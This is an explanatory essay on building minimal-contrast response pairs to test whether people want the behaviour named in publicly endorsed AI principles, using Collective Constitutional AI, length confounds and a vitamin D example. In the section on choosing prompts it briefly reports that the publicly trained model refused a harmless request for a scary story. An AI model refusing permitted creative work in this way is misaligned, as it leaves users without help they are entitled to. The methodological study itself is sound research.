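# Designing pairs of AI responses that test a single publicly endorsed principle

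## Why ordinary pairs of AI answers do not test a principle

Public consultations on AI ask ordinary people how a chatbot should behave. Participants vote on short *statements*, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and often add their own. The organizers then reword the popular statements as *principles*, which are rules for judging answers. An example is "Choose the response that is most respectful". They use these principles to train a language model, the kind of system that produces a chatbot's answers.

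A well-documented consultation of this kind is Collective Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report recruiting 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on one another's statements. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, including the one about racist and sexist things. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and material that no training rule could address, leaving 275 of the submitted statements.

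To select statements, the researchers sorted the voters into two opinion groups, estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement that either group rejects therefore scores low, however much the other group likes it. Statements that scored above about 0.72 became principles, after some splitting, merging and rewording. The researchers then trained a model on these principles using Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares candidate answers against written principles and its choices guide the training.

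Huang and colleagues write that they had no direct measure of whether the trained model did what the public had asked for. They ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and political opinion, and they had people chat with two models at once and pick the reply they preferred, 500 times for each pair of models. These raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness in general, not respectfulness or any other single quality that the public participants had voted for. Their ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness between the model trained on the public's principles and one trained on Anthropic's own, and a barely significant difference in harmlessness.

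Later work has measured whether answers conform to a principle. *C3AI* (2025) reports how often a fine-tuned model's answers beat a baseline model's for each principle. *Reflect* (2026) uses a language model to judge conformity, checks it against 50 human participants, and states that the resulting score does not measure general human preference. These measurements do not show whether people who endorse a statement still want the behavior when they see it in an actual answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that they could have given participants examples of model behavior to help them connect an abstract rule with what it does.

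### How a choice between two answers becomes data

The usual way to find out which behavior people want is to show them a *response pair*, two answers to the same prompt, and ask which is better. Developers collect very large numbers of these choices in *preference datasets*, where each record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

Developers put ordinary pairs together rather casually. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sort the common methods by where the answers come from and how the preferred one is chosen. Both answers may come from one model, or each may come from a different model or person. A human rater or a scoring model then marks the better answer. Some datasets skip this comparison and treat the answer from the model with the higher general ranking as preferred.

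To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items. It assigns every answer a hidden score, usually called its reward. The bigger the gap between two rewards, the more likely a rater is to choose the answer with the higher one. For a prompt x and answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

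The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 88% when the gap is 2. A *reward model* is a model trained on preference data to score responses. Training adjusts its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on gaps, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would not change the probabilities, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device.

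The formula has no term for why a rater chose a response. The recorded choice is the same whether a rater picks A because it is more respectful or because it has a helpful list.

### What goes into a choice

Suppose that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its attributes: how respectful it is, how detailed, how accurate and so on. The attribute that the principle governs is the *target attribute*. Every other difference between two answers is an *off-target difference*. Write d₀ for the difference between A and B in the target attribute and w₀ for the weight that raters give it, and number the other attributes from 1 upwards. The gap in reward between the two answers is then

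gap = w₀d₀ + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

A test of the principle is meant to measure the first term. The sum in brackets is everything else, and the rater's choice depends on the total of both.

In an invented example, the principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful". A user asks why their bread collapsed, and raters compare a *compliant response*, which follows the principle, with a *non-compliant response*, which is condescending. The compliant response is one point more respectful, two points more detailed and one point more accurate. Raters in Group I do not care about respect, so their weights are 0 for respect, 0.5 for detail and 1 for accuracy. Raters in Group II do care about it, and their weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.5. The gap between the responses is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for Group I and 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 for Group II, so both groups choose the compliant response 88% of the time.

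| Pair shown to the raters | Group I (indifferent to respect) | Group II (cares about respect) |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful answer is also more detailed and accurate | 88% choose it | 88% choose it |
| Respectful answer is less detailed and accurate by the same amounts | 12% | 50% |
| Answers differ only in respect | 50% | 73% |

In the top row, large majorities of both groups choose the compliant response. The bracketed sum accounts for all of that preference in one group and only half of it in the other, but the two groups can't be told apart from their votes. The middle row shows the opposite error, where people who want respectful answers appear to have no opinion because the respectful answer was otherwise worse. The percentages distinguish the two groups correctly only in the bottom row.

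Another way to isolate the principle is to balance the off-target differences across many pairs. If the respectful answer is more detailed and accurate in half of the pairs and less so in the other half, the bracketed sums cancel on average. Group II's gaps of 2 and 0 average to 1, exactly its weight on respect, and Group I's average to 0. This works only when averaging the gaps. Averaging the raw percentages gives 69% for Group II instead of 73%, so simple vote shares understate the effect a little. Balancing also works only for the set as a whole, because each individual pair still contains off-target differences.

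Real raters do trade off attributes in this way. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Someone using those pairs to test a principle about truthfulness would have concluded that raters preferred falsehoods.

Ordinary pairs also differ in many ways at once. Huang and Goyal counted how many token insertions, deletions and replacements it takes to turn one answer in a pair into the other, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In the datasets they built with common methods, the average ranged from 370 to 542. When they labelled every answer from the stronger of two models as preferred, the preferred answers contained more emojis, and that difference showed up in the output of models trained on the pairs.

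When two answers differ in this many ways, many principles could explain why a rater chose one of them. Some researchers infer principles from choices, and their instructions to language models assume this. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to list several principles, each about a distinct dimension of quality, that would all explain why the same answer won. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) likewise had a language model list possible reasons for each human choice in a large set of chatbot comparisons. Such lists are useful for forming hypotheses, but they cannot establish which reason moved the rater.

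Collecting more pairs of the same sort helps less than one might hope, because attributes of answers tend to be correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose answers have separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a rater whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, hid both scores from the reward models, and varied the correlation between the two attributes in the training pairs. At a correlation of 0.6, close to UltraFeedback's actual 0.63, the reward model predicted 67.8% of choices on new pairs that resembled its training data. It predicted only 59.7% on pairs where the two attributes favored different answers, where chance is 50%. At a correlation of 0.9, the second figure fell to 57.8%. With unlimited data, a model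 could still separate two partly correlated attributes, but the statistical problem remains at realistic dataset sizes. They therefore recommend that researchers intervene on chosen attributes when collecting data instead of relying on the pairs that happen to be available.

One could instead estimate the bracketed sum and subtract it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* for a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. They added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, and the ranking changed. They warn that the analysis is still observational. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so a statistical model that includes only length cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

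The weighted sum is a simplification, because the value of an attribute can depend on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal degree of concision differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing. The prompt also affects whether the two responses differ on the principle at all. If d₀ is zero, the choice carries no information about the principle, whatever the raters care about. Two bread recipes, for example, will seldom differ in how racist they are. Collective Constitutional AI used the same set of harmful prompts to produce the training pairs for both models, and Huang and colleagues say that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have yielded more relevant pairs.

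So a useful pair has to differ noticeably in the target attribute and in nothing else that raters care about. A *minimal-contrast pair* is one built to come as close to that as possible.

### Where the idea comes from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, which are words that differ in only one sound. "Pat" and "bat" mean different things, so p and b must be separate sounds in English. "Pat" and "bin" would not show this, since any of their sounds might carry the difference in meaning.

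Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, applied the method to language models on a large scale. They generated 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Like a rater's choice, probability depends on several things at once, including a sentence's length and vocabulary. Warstadt and colleagues therefore kept the two sentences equally long and let them differ in at most one vocabulary item. Their templates sometimes produced odd sentences ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair were equally odd, so the oddness did not affect the comparison. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) later criticized the sentences as often implausible and low in structural variety. Designers of response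 pairs face the same trade-off between control and realism, because two answers can match perfectly and still resemble nothing a chatbot's users would read.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, revised whole texts rather than single sentences. They paid crowd workers to reverse the verdicts of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One classifier trained on the original reviews labelled 79.3% of originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones. It had relied on features that accompany positive or negative reviews, such as mentions of genre, and the revisions kept those features while reversing the verdict. When trained on both kinds of review, it labelled 81.7% of originals and 92.0% of revisions correctly.

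A less famous result from the same study may matter more for pairs of long answers. Two workers revised each review, and Kaushik and colleagues compared which positions in the text they had altered. The overlap averaged about 25% and fell to 16% for the longest reviews. Many different small edits can reverse the verdict of a text of any length, so telling editors to make "no unnecessary changes" does not determine which edit they make. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) adds that editors who follow simple patterns may alter only a few of the features that matter. For example, someone who tries to make an answer respectful by deleting an insult may leave it condescending.

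In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts do the editing. The makers of ten datasets changed their own test items in small ways that usually change the correct label. Models scored up to 25% lower on the altered items. Gardner and colleagues caution that a contrast set can expose a failure but cannot confirm that a model has understood the task, since nobody can write out every relevant variation.

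All of these projects had correct labels that were known in advance, such as which sentence was grammatical or what sentiment a revised review expressed. Other people could therefore check the labels, as twenty validators did for each type of sentence pair in BLiMP. Raters' preferences have no correct label known in advance, because they are what the comparison is meant to measure. Checkers can still confirm which answer is more respectful and what else differs between the two, but they have to do this separately from the raters' vote.

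## From a public statement to one testable difference

A minimal-contrast pair needs one target attribute, but public statements rarely name exactly one. A designer therefore splits the statement into clauses, picks one, and describes what a response that follows it looks like. The designer then decides what the other response does instead and how much the two should differ, and finds prompts where that difference can show up. Each decision changes what the raters' votes mean, so it's worth writing them all down before anyone drafts a response.

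### Splitting and merging

A clause is a part of a statement that prescribes one behavior. Two parts of a statement are separate clauses if an answer can follow one and break the other. One statement in Collective Constitutional AI is that the AI should discourage self-harm and should not show users how to do it. These are separate clauses because an answer can refuse to describe methods without discouraging the user. If the compliant answer follows both clauses and the non-compliant answer breaks both, a preference for the compliant answer could come from either clause.

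Huang and colleagues also split statements, but they did it to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution. That list of training principles contained 95 distinct ideas, sometimes several in one principle. The researchers were reusing Anthropic's training method and thought it would work more reliably on a public constitution of similar length and density. Two people independently split the public's statements into ideas and settled disagreements by consensus. The team then took the statements with the most agreement across both opinion groups until they had 95 ideas, which set the cutoff at about 0.72. The finished public constitution has 75 principles, so some still contain more than one idea.

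Language models can do the splitting too. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, had GPT-4.1 break up people's written descriptions of how AI should behave. One person wanted an AI that is friendly and uplifting, shows nothing vile or unethical, remembers past conversations and is always respectful. The published result lists three principles, omitting the request for respect and keeping "friendly and uplifting" together, although an answer can be friendly without being uplifting, such as when it delivers bad news. That may be good enough for drafting a constitution, but someone designing response pairs would have to check the output and split it further.

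After splitting the statements, Huang and colleagues merged similar ones so that an idea would not get extra weight in training just because several participants had submitted it. Three people did this independently and again settled differences by consensus. Some merges do no harm to a test. For example, "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased" mean the same thing, so one set of response pairs can test both.

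Other merges combined statements that contained different requests. One request was for "thoughtful and truthful answers" to users' questions, and another was for help with information "in an honest manner". They were merged into a principle of choosing the response that best assists users and informs them in "the most thoughtful, truthful, and honest manner". This principle contains at least four requirements. Even truthfulness and honesty differ, since a sincere speaker can be wrong and a dishonest one can mislead with a literally true sentence.

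If the compliant answer is better on all four counts, we can't tell from the votes which of them the raters cared about, because the off-target differences are now within the principle itself. If each answer is better on some counts, the principle doesn't determine which one is compliant. Suppose someone shares a poem and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. One answer says bluntly that it isn't, while the other praises the poem's strengths and never gives a verdict. The blunt answer is more truthful, but the gentle one is, in one sense, more thoughtful.

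Nobody voted on the merged wording, either. Participants cast an average of 34 votes each on a pool of about 275 statements, so most people who endorsed one of the two original statements probably never saw the other. A designer can avoid much of this trouble by using the original statements. The one about "an honest manner" has its own votes and is a reasonable starting point for testing honesty. Truthfulness is harder to test because its original statement already combined "thoughtful and truthful", and you can't tell from an "Agree" vote whether the voter cared about both qualities.

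### What rewording changes

Constitutional AI needs rules for picking between two answers, so Huang and colleagues put the statements into the template "Choose the response that…" and otherwise changed them as little as they could. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Even this light edit turns a standard that an answer can meet on its own into a comparison between answers. Suppose three answers to the same question are courteous, plain and rude. The plain answer arguably satisfies the original statement, but it loses to the courteous one under the reworded principle, which favors only the most respectful answer. A choice between the courteous and plain answers therefore tests the reworded principle, but it may not test anything the participants endorsed. Pairing the plain answer with the rude one is a safer way to test what they endorsed.

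The phrasing may matter in other ways. *C3AI* used a language model to reword 185 items as principles, and reviewers found that 88.5% needed no correction. A second model then used each principle to choose between answers that people had already compared. The odds that its choice matched the human one were 27% higher for positively phrased principles ("most reliable") than for negatively phrased ones, and 5% lower for principles about traits than for principles about behaviors. Most of the principles compared differed in content as well as phrasing, so content may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the original statement next to the reworded principle.

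### What the other answer does instead

After choosing a clause, the designer describes how a response would follow it, in terms that two readers could check. "Is respectful" is hard to check, so the designer might instead write "answers without remarking on the user's intelligence". Some statements can't be described this way. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) single out "most acceptable", a phrase in the public constitution, as too vague to act on.

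A response pair needs a short note on what complying with the principle means in that case. OpenAI uses such notes to test whether its models follow its Model Spec, a public document about how they should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) identifies 225 clauses in the document and tests them with 596 prompts, each with its own note. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and the user asks for three. According to the note, only a single haiku complies. People labelled hypothetical answers to each prompt as compliant or non-compliant, and the team checked that grading with the note led to the same verdicts. This procedure measures compliance, not which answer people prefer.

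The non-compliant answer can omit the behavior, do the opposite, or do less of it. This choice affects what the comparison tests, as an example in the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) shows. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The compliant answer says that it can't use miles and gives the distance as about 150 million kilometers. One non-compliant answer gives the kilometers without mentioning the restriction, and another refuses to help. If raters preferred the compliant answer to the first of these, that would be evidence that they want the explanation. If they preferred it to the refusal, they might only want the distance.

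When a statement asks the AI to do something, the best comparison is usually a response that omits the behavior and keeps the rest of the answer the same. Raters notice the difference more easily if the response does the opposite, but that tests something else. People who prefer a courteous answer to an insulting one have shown that they dislike insults, and they may be indifferent between a courteous answer and a plain one. When a statement prohibits something, the non-compliant response has to do it, so testing "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" requires a response that says something racist or sexist. For qualities that every answer has to some degree, such as being easy to understand, a response with less of the quality is a suitable comparison.

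The designer also has to decide how big the difference should be. If the two answers differ only in the target attribute, the gap in reward between them is w₀d₀. When raters give the attribute a weight of 1, 62% of votes go to the compliant answer if the difference is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2, though the raters' values haven't changed. A designer who gets 62% for one principle and 88% for another therefore can't conclude that people care more about the second, unless the differences were similar in size.

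Labeling one answer compliant and the other noncompliant doesn't specify how much they differ. Guo and Wolfe's grading model scores compliance from 1 to 7, and only 6 and 7 count as compliant, so two answers that score 5 and 6 get opposite labels, just like two that score 1 and 7. A concrete description of the difference, such as "one sentence" or "one insult", is better. More of a quality is also not always better, since readers might welcome one sentence of doubt but get tired of doubt in every sentence. Showing this would require separate pairs at each level.

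### Choosing the prompts

A prompt is useful only if the clause applies to it. OpenAI's Model Spec asks for balance on contested questions, but in one of its examples a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The right answer is a plain yes, and calling the question complex violates the Spec. Using that prompt to test whether people want balanced answers would make balance look silly. He et al. note that Constitutional AI has no step that checks whether a rule applies to a given conversation. A designer also can't rely on a single language model for this check. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, different models agreed about 83% of the time on whether a principle applied to a pair, and a single model agreed with itself on repeated runs only 87% of the time.

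The prompt must also allow a reasonable answer to either follow the principle or not. Two of the researchers on Collective Constitutional AI wrote prompts to bring out differences between their models, including "Tell me a very scary story about death", which was relevant to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". The model trained on the public constitution refused to tell the story. As a test of what people want, though, this prompt is biased against the principle, because an answer that follows it has to deny the user's request. "Tell me a story about a lighthouse" would work better, since a good story about a lighthouse may be scary or not.

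Finally, one prompt is not enough, because raters may have opinions about its topic. Guo and Wolfe use an average of fewer than three prompts per clause and describe the result as a low-resolution view. That trade-off is sensible when the aim is to cover a whole document, but a test of one clause would be better with many more prompts on varied topics.

### A worked example: confidence

Principle 68 of the public constitution favors the answer "least likely to provide information without high confidence" that it is valid. It began as one of the researchers' own 21 statements: "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity." Huang and colleagues put it in a group of 13 statements about reliability and honesty, which they reduced to eight, but they didn't merge it with any others, so the principle has a single source. The rewording replaced "never" with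 "least likely", which again turned a standard into a comparison.

Suppose a user asks, "Does taking vitamin D prevent colds?" The designer first has to check whether the evidence leaves the answer uncertain. Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections*, pooled 40 placebo-controlled trials with 61,589 participants. Of the people who took vitamin D, 48.9% had at least one infection, compared with 49.6% of those who took a placebo. The pooled odds of infection were 6% lower with vitamin D, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% lower to no difference, just short of statistical significance. The same team's 2021 analysis had found a similar effect that was just significant. These figures cover all acute respiratory infections, including flu and pneumonia. The 2025 analysis also found no significant effect on upper respiratory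 infections, the group that includes colds. A 2026 review, *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion*, cites the newer result as a reason not to present vitamin D as a general way to prevent respiratory infections.

The best short answer is therefore that vitamin D does not prevent colds for most people, though a small benefit remains possible. If the claim in the answers were instead that vitamin D makes "little or no difference", the trials would support it rather well, leaving hardly any uncertainty to flag.

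An AI can follow the principle here by withholding the claim and saying that the evidence isn't good enough to answer, or by making the claim and flagging the uncertainty.

| Answer to the vitamin D question | If the principle means "withhold" | If the principle means "flag" |
|---|---|---|
| Says that vitamin D does not prevent colds | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Says the same and adds that the evidence is uncertain | Breaks it | Follows it |
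| Declines to say, for lack of good evidence | Follows it | Follows it |

If the principle requires flagging, the flagged answer complies, but if it requires withholding, the same answer doesn't. The two readings also lead to different pairs. To test flagging, the designer compares the flagged answer with the plain one, and both contain the claim. The test for withholding compares the plain answer with the one that declines, so only the plain answer tells the user anything about colds.

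How often raters choose the flagged answer over the plain one does not show how often they would choose an answer that withholds the health claim. Suppose two groups of raters both value the flag at one point, so each chooses the flagged answer over the plain one 73% of the time. Group A wants a usable answer and rates the withholding answer 1.5 points below the plain one, so it chooses the withholding answer over the plain one 18% of the time. Group B would rather have no health claim than a doubtful one and rates the withholding answer 1 point above the plain one, so it chooses the withholding answer 73% of the time.

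### Whose reading is it?

The wording of the statement favors withholding. "Never provide information unless" reads like an instruction to keep quiet, and an answer that flags its doubts still provides the doubtful claim. The argument for flagging is that an AI may be very confident that the evidence is uncertain, and a flagged answer reports this. Flagging is also more natural for an assistant that people consult for information. Both readings are defensible, so a designer who picks one adds something the voters did not say.

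Huang and colleagues came across both readings but did not pursue them. They asked the model trained on the public constitution whether it agreed with the principle. The reply first endorsed accuracy, then said that "withholding or qualifying information" because of lower confidence could limit transparency. Huang and colleagues counted the reply as agreement, though its second half objects to both ways of following the principle. Elsewhere they acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to implement it.

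Readers interpret rules differently in practice. He and colleagues gave five language models 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution and asked whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. A rule like "minimize harm" can be read as covering only physical injury, or hurt feelings and damaged reputations as well. When He and colleagues told the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, for example narrowly or by their purpose, disagreement usually fell. So a written interpretation helps judges agree, at least when the judges are models, but the public may have had a different one in mind.

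He et al. also tried rewriting rules until different readings led to the same verdict. Rewriting a public statement this way would produce text that nobody voted on, so it is better to leave the statement unchanged and attach the reading as a separate note.

The designer could then ask participants to confirm the note. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing principles with human decisions on concrete cases, drawn from diverse contexts and cultural backgrounds, and the vitamin D question could be one such case. The designer would show all three answers, in random order, to people who endorsed the statement and ask which answers do what it says. Participants could pick several or none. The designer has to keep this question separate from which answer participants would like to receive, or they may simply label their favorite as compliant. The designer should also recruit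 different people to rate the pairs, since anyone who has done this exercise knows what the pairs are about.

If most participants accept the flagged answer, the designer can use flagging. If most accept only the answer that declines, a flagging pair would test a rule they did not endorse. If they split, the fair course is to write two specifications and report the results separately. The specification below assumes that participants accept flagging.

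| Item | Specification for the flagging contrast |
|---|---|
| Public statement | "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity." |
| Reading under test | When the evidence for a claim is uncertain, the answer may make the claim but must say that it is uncertain. |
| Confirmation | Share of participants who accepted the flagged answer as following the statement, with the minimum share set in advance |
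| Prompt | "Does taking vitamin D prevent colds?" |
| Claim in both answers | For most people, taking vitamin D does not prevent colds. |
| Compliant answer | Makes the claim and says that the evidence for it is uncertain |
| Non-compliant answer | Makes the claim and says nothing about certainty (omission). It does not say "definitely" or "proven", which would test overclaiming instead. |
| Size of the difference | One sentence of moderate doubt, attached to the claim |
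| Same in both answers | All other facts and advice, tone, layout and, as far as possible, length |
| Not allowed as the flag | Advice to consult other sources or a general remark that AI can be wrong, since other public principles cover these; new facts about the trials |
| Further prompts | Questions on other topics, mostly outside health, where someone has checked that the evidence is similarly unsettled |
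| Scope of the result | Flagging against silence about certainty, at this strength. It does not cover withholding. |

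## Length, tone, helpfulness and quality as rival explanations

The vitamin D specification requires two answers with the same facts, tone, layout and length, only one of which says that the evidence is uncertain. This is hard to do because the extra sentence makes the answer longer and less confident, and perhaps more useful. Raters who choose the answer with that sentence may be responding to any of these differences.

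An off-target difference biases a test only if it tends to accompany compliance and raters care about it. Whether it accompanies compliance depends on the principle. Existing ratings can give at least a rough indication of how much raters care about it.

### Which differences go with higher ratings

PRISM is a public dataset of conversations from late 2023 in which people from many countries chatted with language models and rated the answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes it as focused on value-laden and controversial topics. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 of its answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 participants.

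Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated every answer from 1 to 100. Most did this about six times. Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer and fitted this equation:

rating = conversation baseline + β₁ × feature 1 + … + β₁₂ × feature 12 + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation baseline is the same for every answer that one participant received to one prompt. A generous rater or an easy question therefore can't create a link between a feature and the ratings, because the equation only compares answers to the same prompt. The model effect absorbs the general quality of the model that wrote the answer, and the position effect absorbs its place on the screen. Each β is the number of rating points that go with one standard deviation of the feature, which is a measure of how much the feature usually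 varies among answers to the same prompt. These are eight of the twelve:

| Feature of the answer | How the researchers measured it | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Computed similarity between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | Phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Lines with list items, headings or bold text | +1.93 |
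| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, invented dialogue and repetition | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | Score from a rule-based program | +0.19 |
| Praise and validation | Phrases such as "great question" | +0.09 |
| Caution | Words and phrases such as "risk" and "consult a" | +0.05 |

Length has the largest coefficient, and it may also affect how raters perceive the target attribute. When participants described their favorite answer after each conversation, they tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. The density of names and numbers had almost no relation to how factual an answer seemed. So if the truthful answer in a pair is also longer, raters may sincerely report that they chose it for its truthfulness when its length gave them that impression.

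These figures are all associations, since nobody lengthened an answer to see whether its rating rose. The answers also came from 2023 models with a cap on length, and 12.9% of the answers stopped mid-sentence. The median answer had 57 words, and people may feel differently about an extra 50 words in a 500-word answer.

The near-zero coefficient for caution is weak evidence that people don't care about caution, because the word list measures caution poorly. It counts "risk" in a remark about investments just as it does in a safety warning, and it doesn't distinguish fitting warnings from routine ones. The count was also unrelated to how safe participants thought an answer was.

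### Length

Some principles lengthen answers more than others. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares criteria that require an answer to include something with criteria that require it to leave something out. During training, longer answers met more of the inclusion criteria, while length had essentially no relation to meeting the omission criteria. Principles that require a flag, an explanation or several viewpoints will therefore usually make the compliant answer longer. A prohibition may make it shorter, since the non-compliant answer has to contain the forbidden remark.

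In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models side by side. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of it being chosen. A flag such as "The evidence for this is uncertain and could still change" adds about 60 characters. If the same relationship held, raters who don't care about uncertainty would choose the flagged answer about 57% of the time. That probably overstates the effect of length alone, because the longer answers in this experiment also tended to be more specific.

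Suppose the plain answer about vitamin D makes four points in 50 words, and the flag adds a fifth point in ten words. The designer can leave the lengths alone or equalize them in three ways:

| Method | Flagged answer | Plain answer | What differs apart from the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the lengths alone | 5 points, 60 words | 4 points, 50 words | Length |
| Cut a point from the flagged answer | 4 points, 50 words | 4 points, 50 words | The plain answer has a point that the flagged one lacks |
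| Tighten the wording of the flagged answer | 5 points, 50 words | 4 points, 50 words | Density: 10 words per point against 12.5 |
| Pad the plain answer | 5 points, 60 words | 4 points, 60 words | Density: 12 words per point against 15 |

The flagged answer contains everything in the plain answer and one thing more. The two can have the same number of words only if the flagged answer loses something or they differ in density.

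If a designer offsets the flag's length by cutting a point elsewhere, the flagged answer becomes slightly less useful. A rater may then choose the plain answer because it includes, for example, a tip about washing your hands. Tightening the wording instead keeps all the facts but can make the answer sound curt. It can also remove needed hedges, which are easy to cut. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small model with a length penalty. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training a model is different from editing one answer, but a designer who asks a model to shorten the flagged answer should check that the flag is still there and as strong as before.

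**Padding the shorter answer.** A designer might add "This is a question that many people ask every winter" to the plain answer, which makes it ten words longer but tells the user nothing more. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write answers in several styles and judge them against its ordinary answers. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost more often than they won, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. GPT-4 apparently favored long answers for the information in them, and human readers may well do the same. If so, padding would make the plain answer worse, and the flagged answer could win for that reason alone.

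Adding useful content to make a response longer causes the opposite problem. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers compare AI-written legal documents of deliberately different quality, where the better document was nearly always longer. They then had the model rewrite the weaker document so that it was longer than the better one by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers' preference for the better document dropped from 70.3% to 43.7%. If only the length had changed, the midpoint of 57% would estimate the preference at equal length. But Yang and colleagues caution that the longer version may also contain more useful analysis.

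In their original comparisons, lawyers chose the better, longer document 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest (at most 337 words) and 66% when it was largest (more than 960 words). This may be because people notice which document is longer but pay less attention to how much longer it is. If so, a designer who gets two answers to nearly the same length should still vary which one is slightly longer.

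**Letting length vary and measuring it.** The designer can also balance length across the pairs by writing short and long versions of both answers. A regression then estimates the preference at equal length:

log-odds of choosing the compliant answer = β₀ + β₁ × (length of compliant answer − length of non-compliant answer)

When the lengths are equal, the second term is zero and β₀ is the preference that remains. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applies this formula to reward models. On a set of ethical comparisons, all the models it tested preferred longer texts, but their accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of their uncorrected accuracy. On another test, where swapping a pronoun always changed the length by the same amount, the method could not isolate the effect of length. A designer who adds the same ten-word flag to every answer and changes nothing else has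 the same problem.

This approach keeps the answers natural but needs more pairs and more raters. It also assumes that length has the same effect across topics, prompts and participants. In PRISM, length had a larger effect on controversial topics and after long prompts, and its effect differed considerably between participants. As in the leaderboard analysis by Li and colleagues, the regression can't separate length from other features that vary with it.

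For a short flag, cutting a minor point from the flagged answer is probably the best first choice because it puts the compliant answer at a disadvantage. If the flagged answer still wins without the hand-washing tip, its length and other content are unlikely to be the reason. A loss is harder to interpret, since raters may have preferred the other answer because it included the tip. Padding the other answer favors the flagged one, so a narrow win for the flagged answer is then only weak evidence that raters preferred the flag. None of this applies when the extra length is part of the behavior, as with a principle that asks for thorough answers.

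### Lists and headings

Answers that follow principles about clarity or balance tend to use lists. A model that has to present several viewpoints will often give each one a bullet point, while the non-compliant answer remains a paragraph. In PRISM, participants rated answers with lists and headings as more helpful, so raters could prefer the compliant answer for its layout.

Layout is the easiest item on the list to hold fixed, because the designer can put both answers in plain paragraphs or give both the same number of bullet points. Simple rules can remove most of the differences. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use word substitutions and other rules to neutralize formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases in answers, and check that the numbers in mathematics and code are unchanged. They acknowledge that such edits occasionally alter useful information. Removing the layout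 can also make answers harder to use, as when eight steps for resetting a router are run together in a paragraph. Both answers get worse, and if the principle is about being easy to understand, the designer may have removed the best way to satisfy it.

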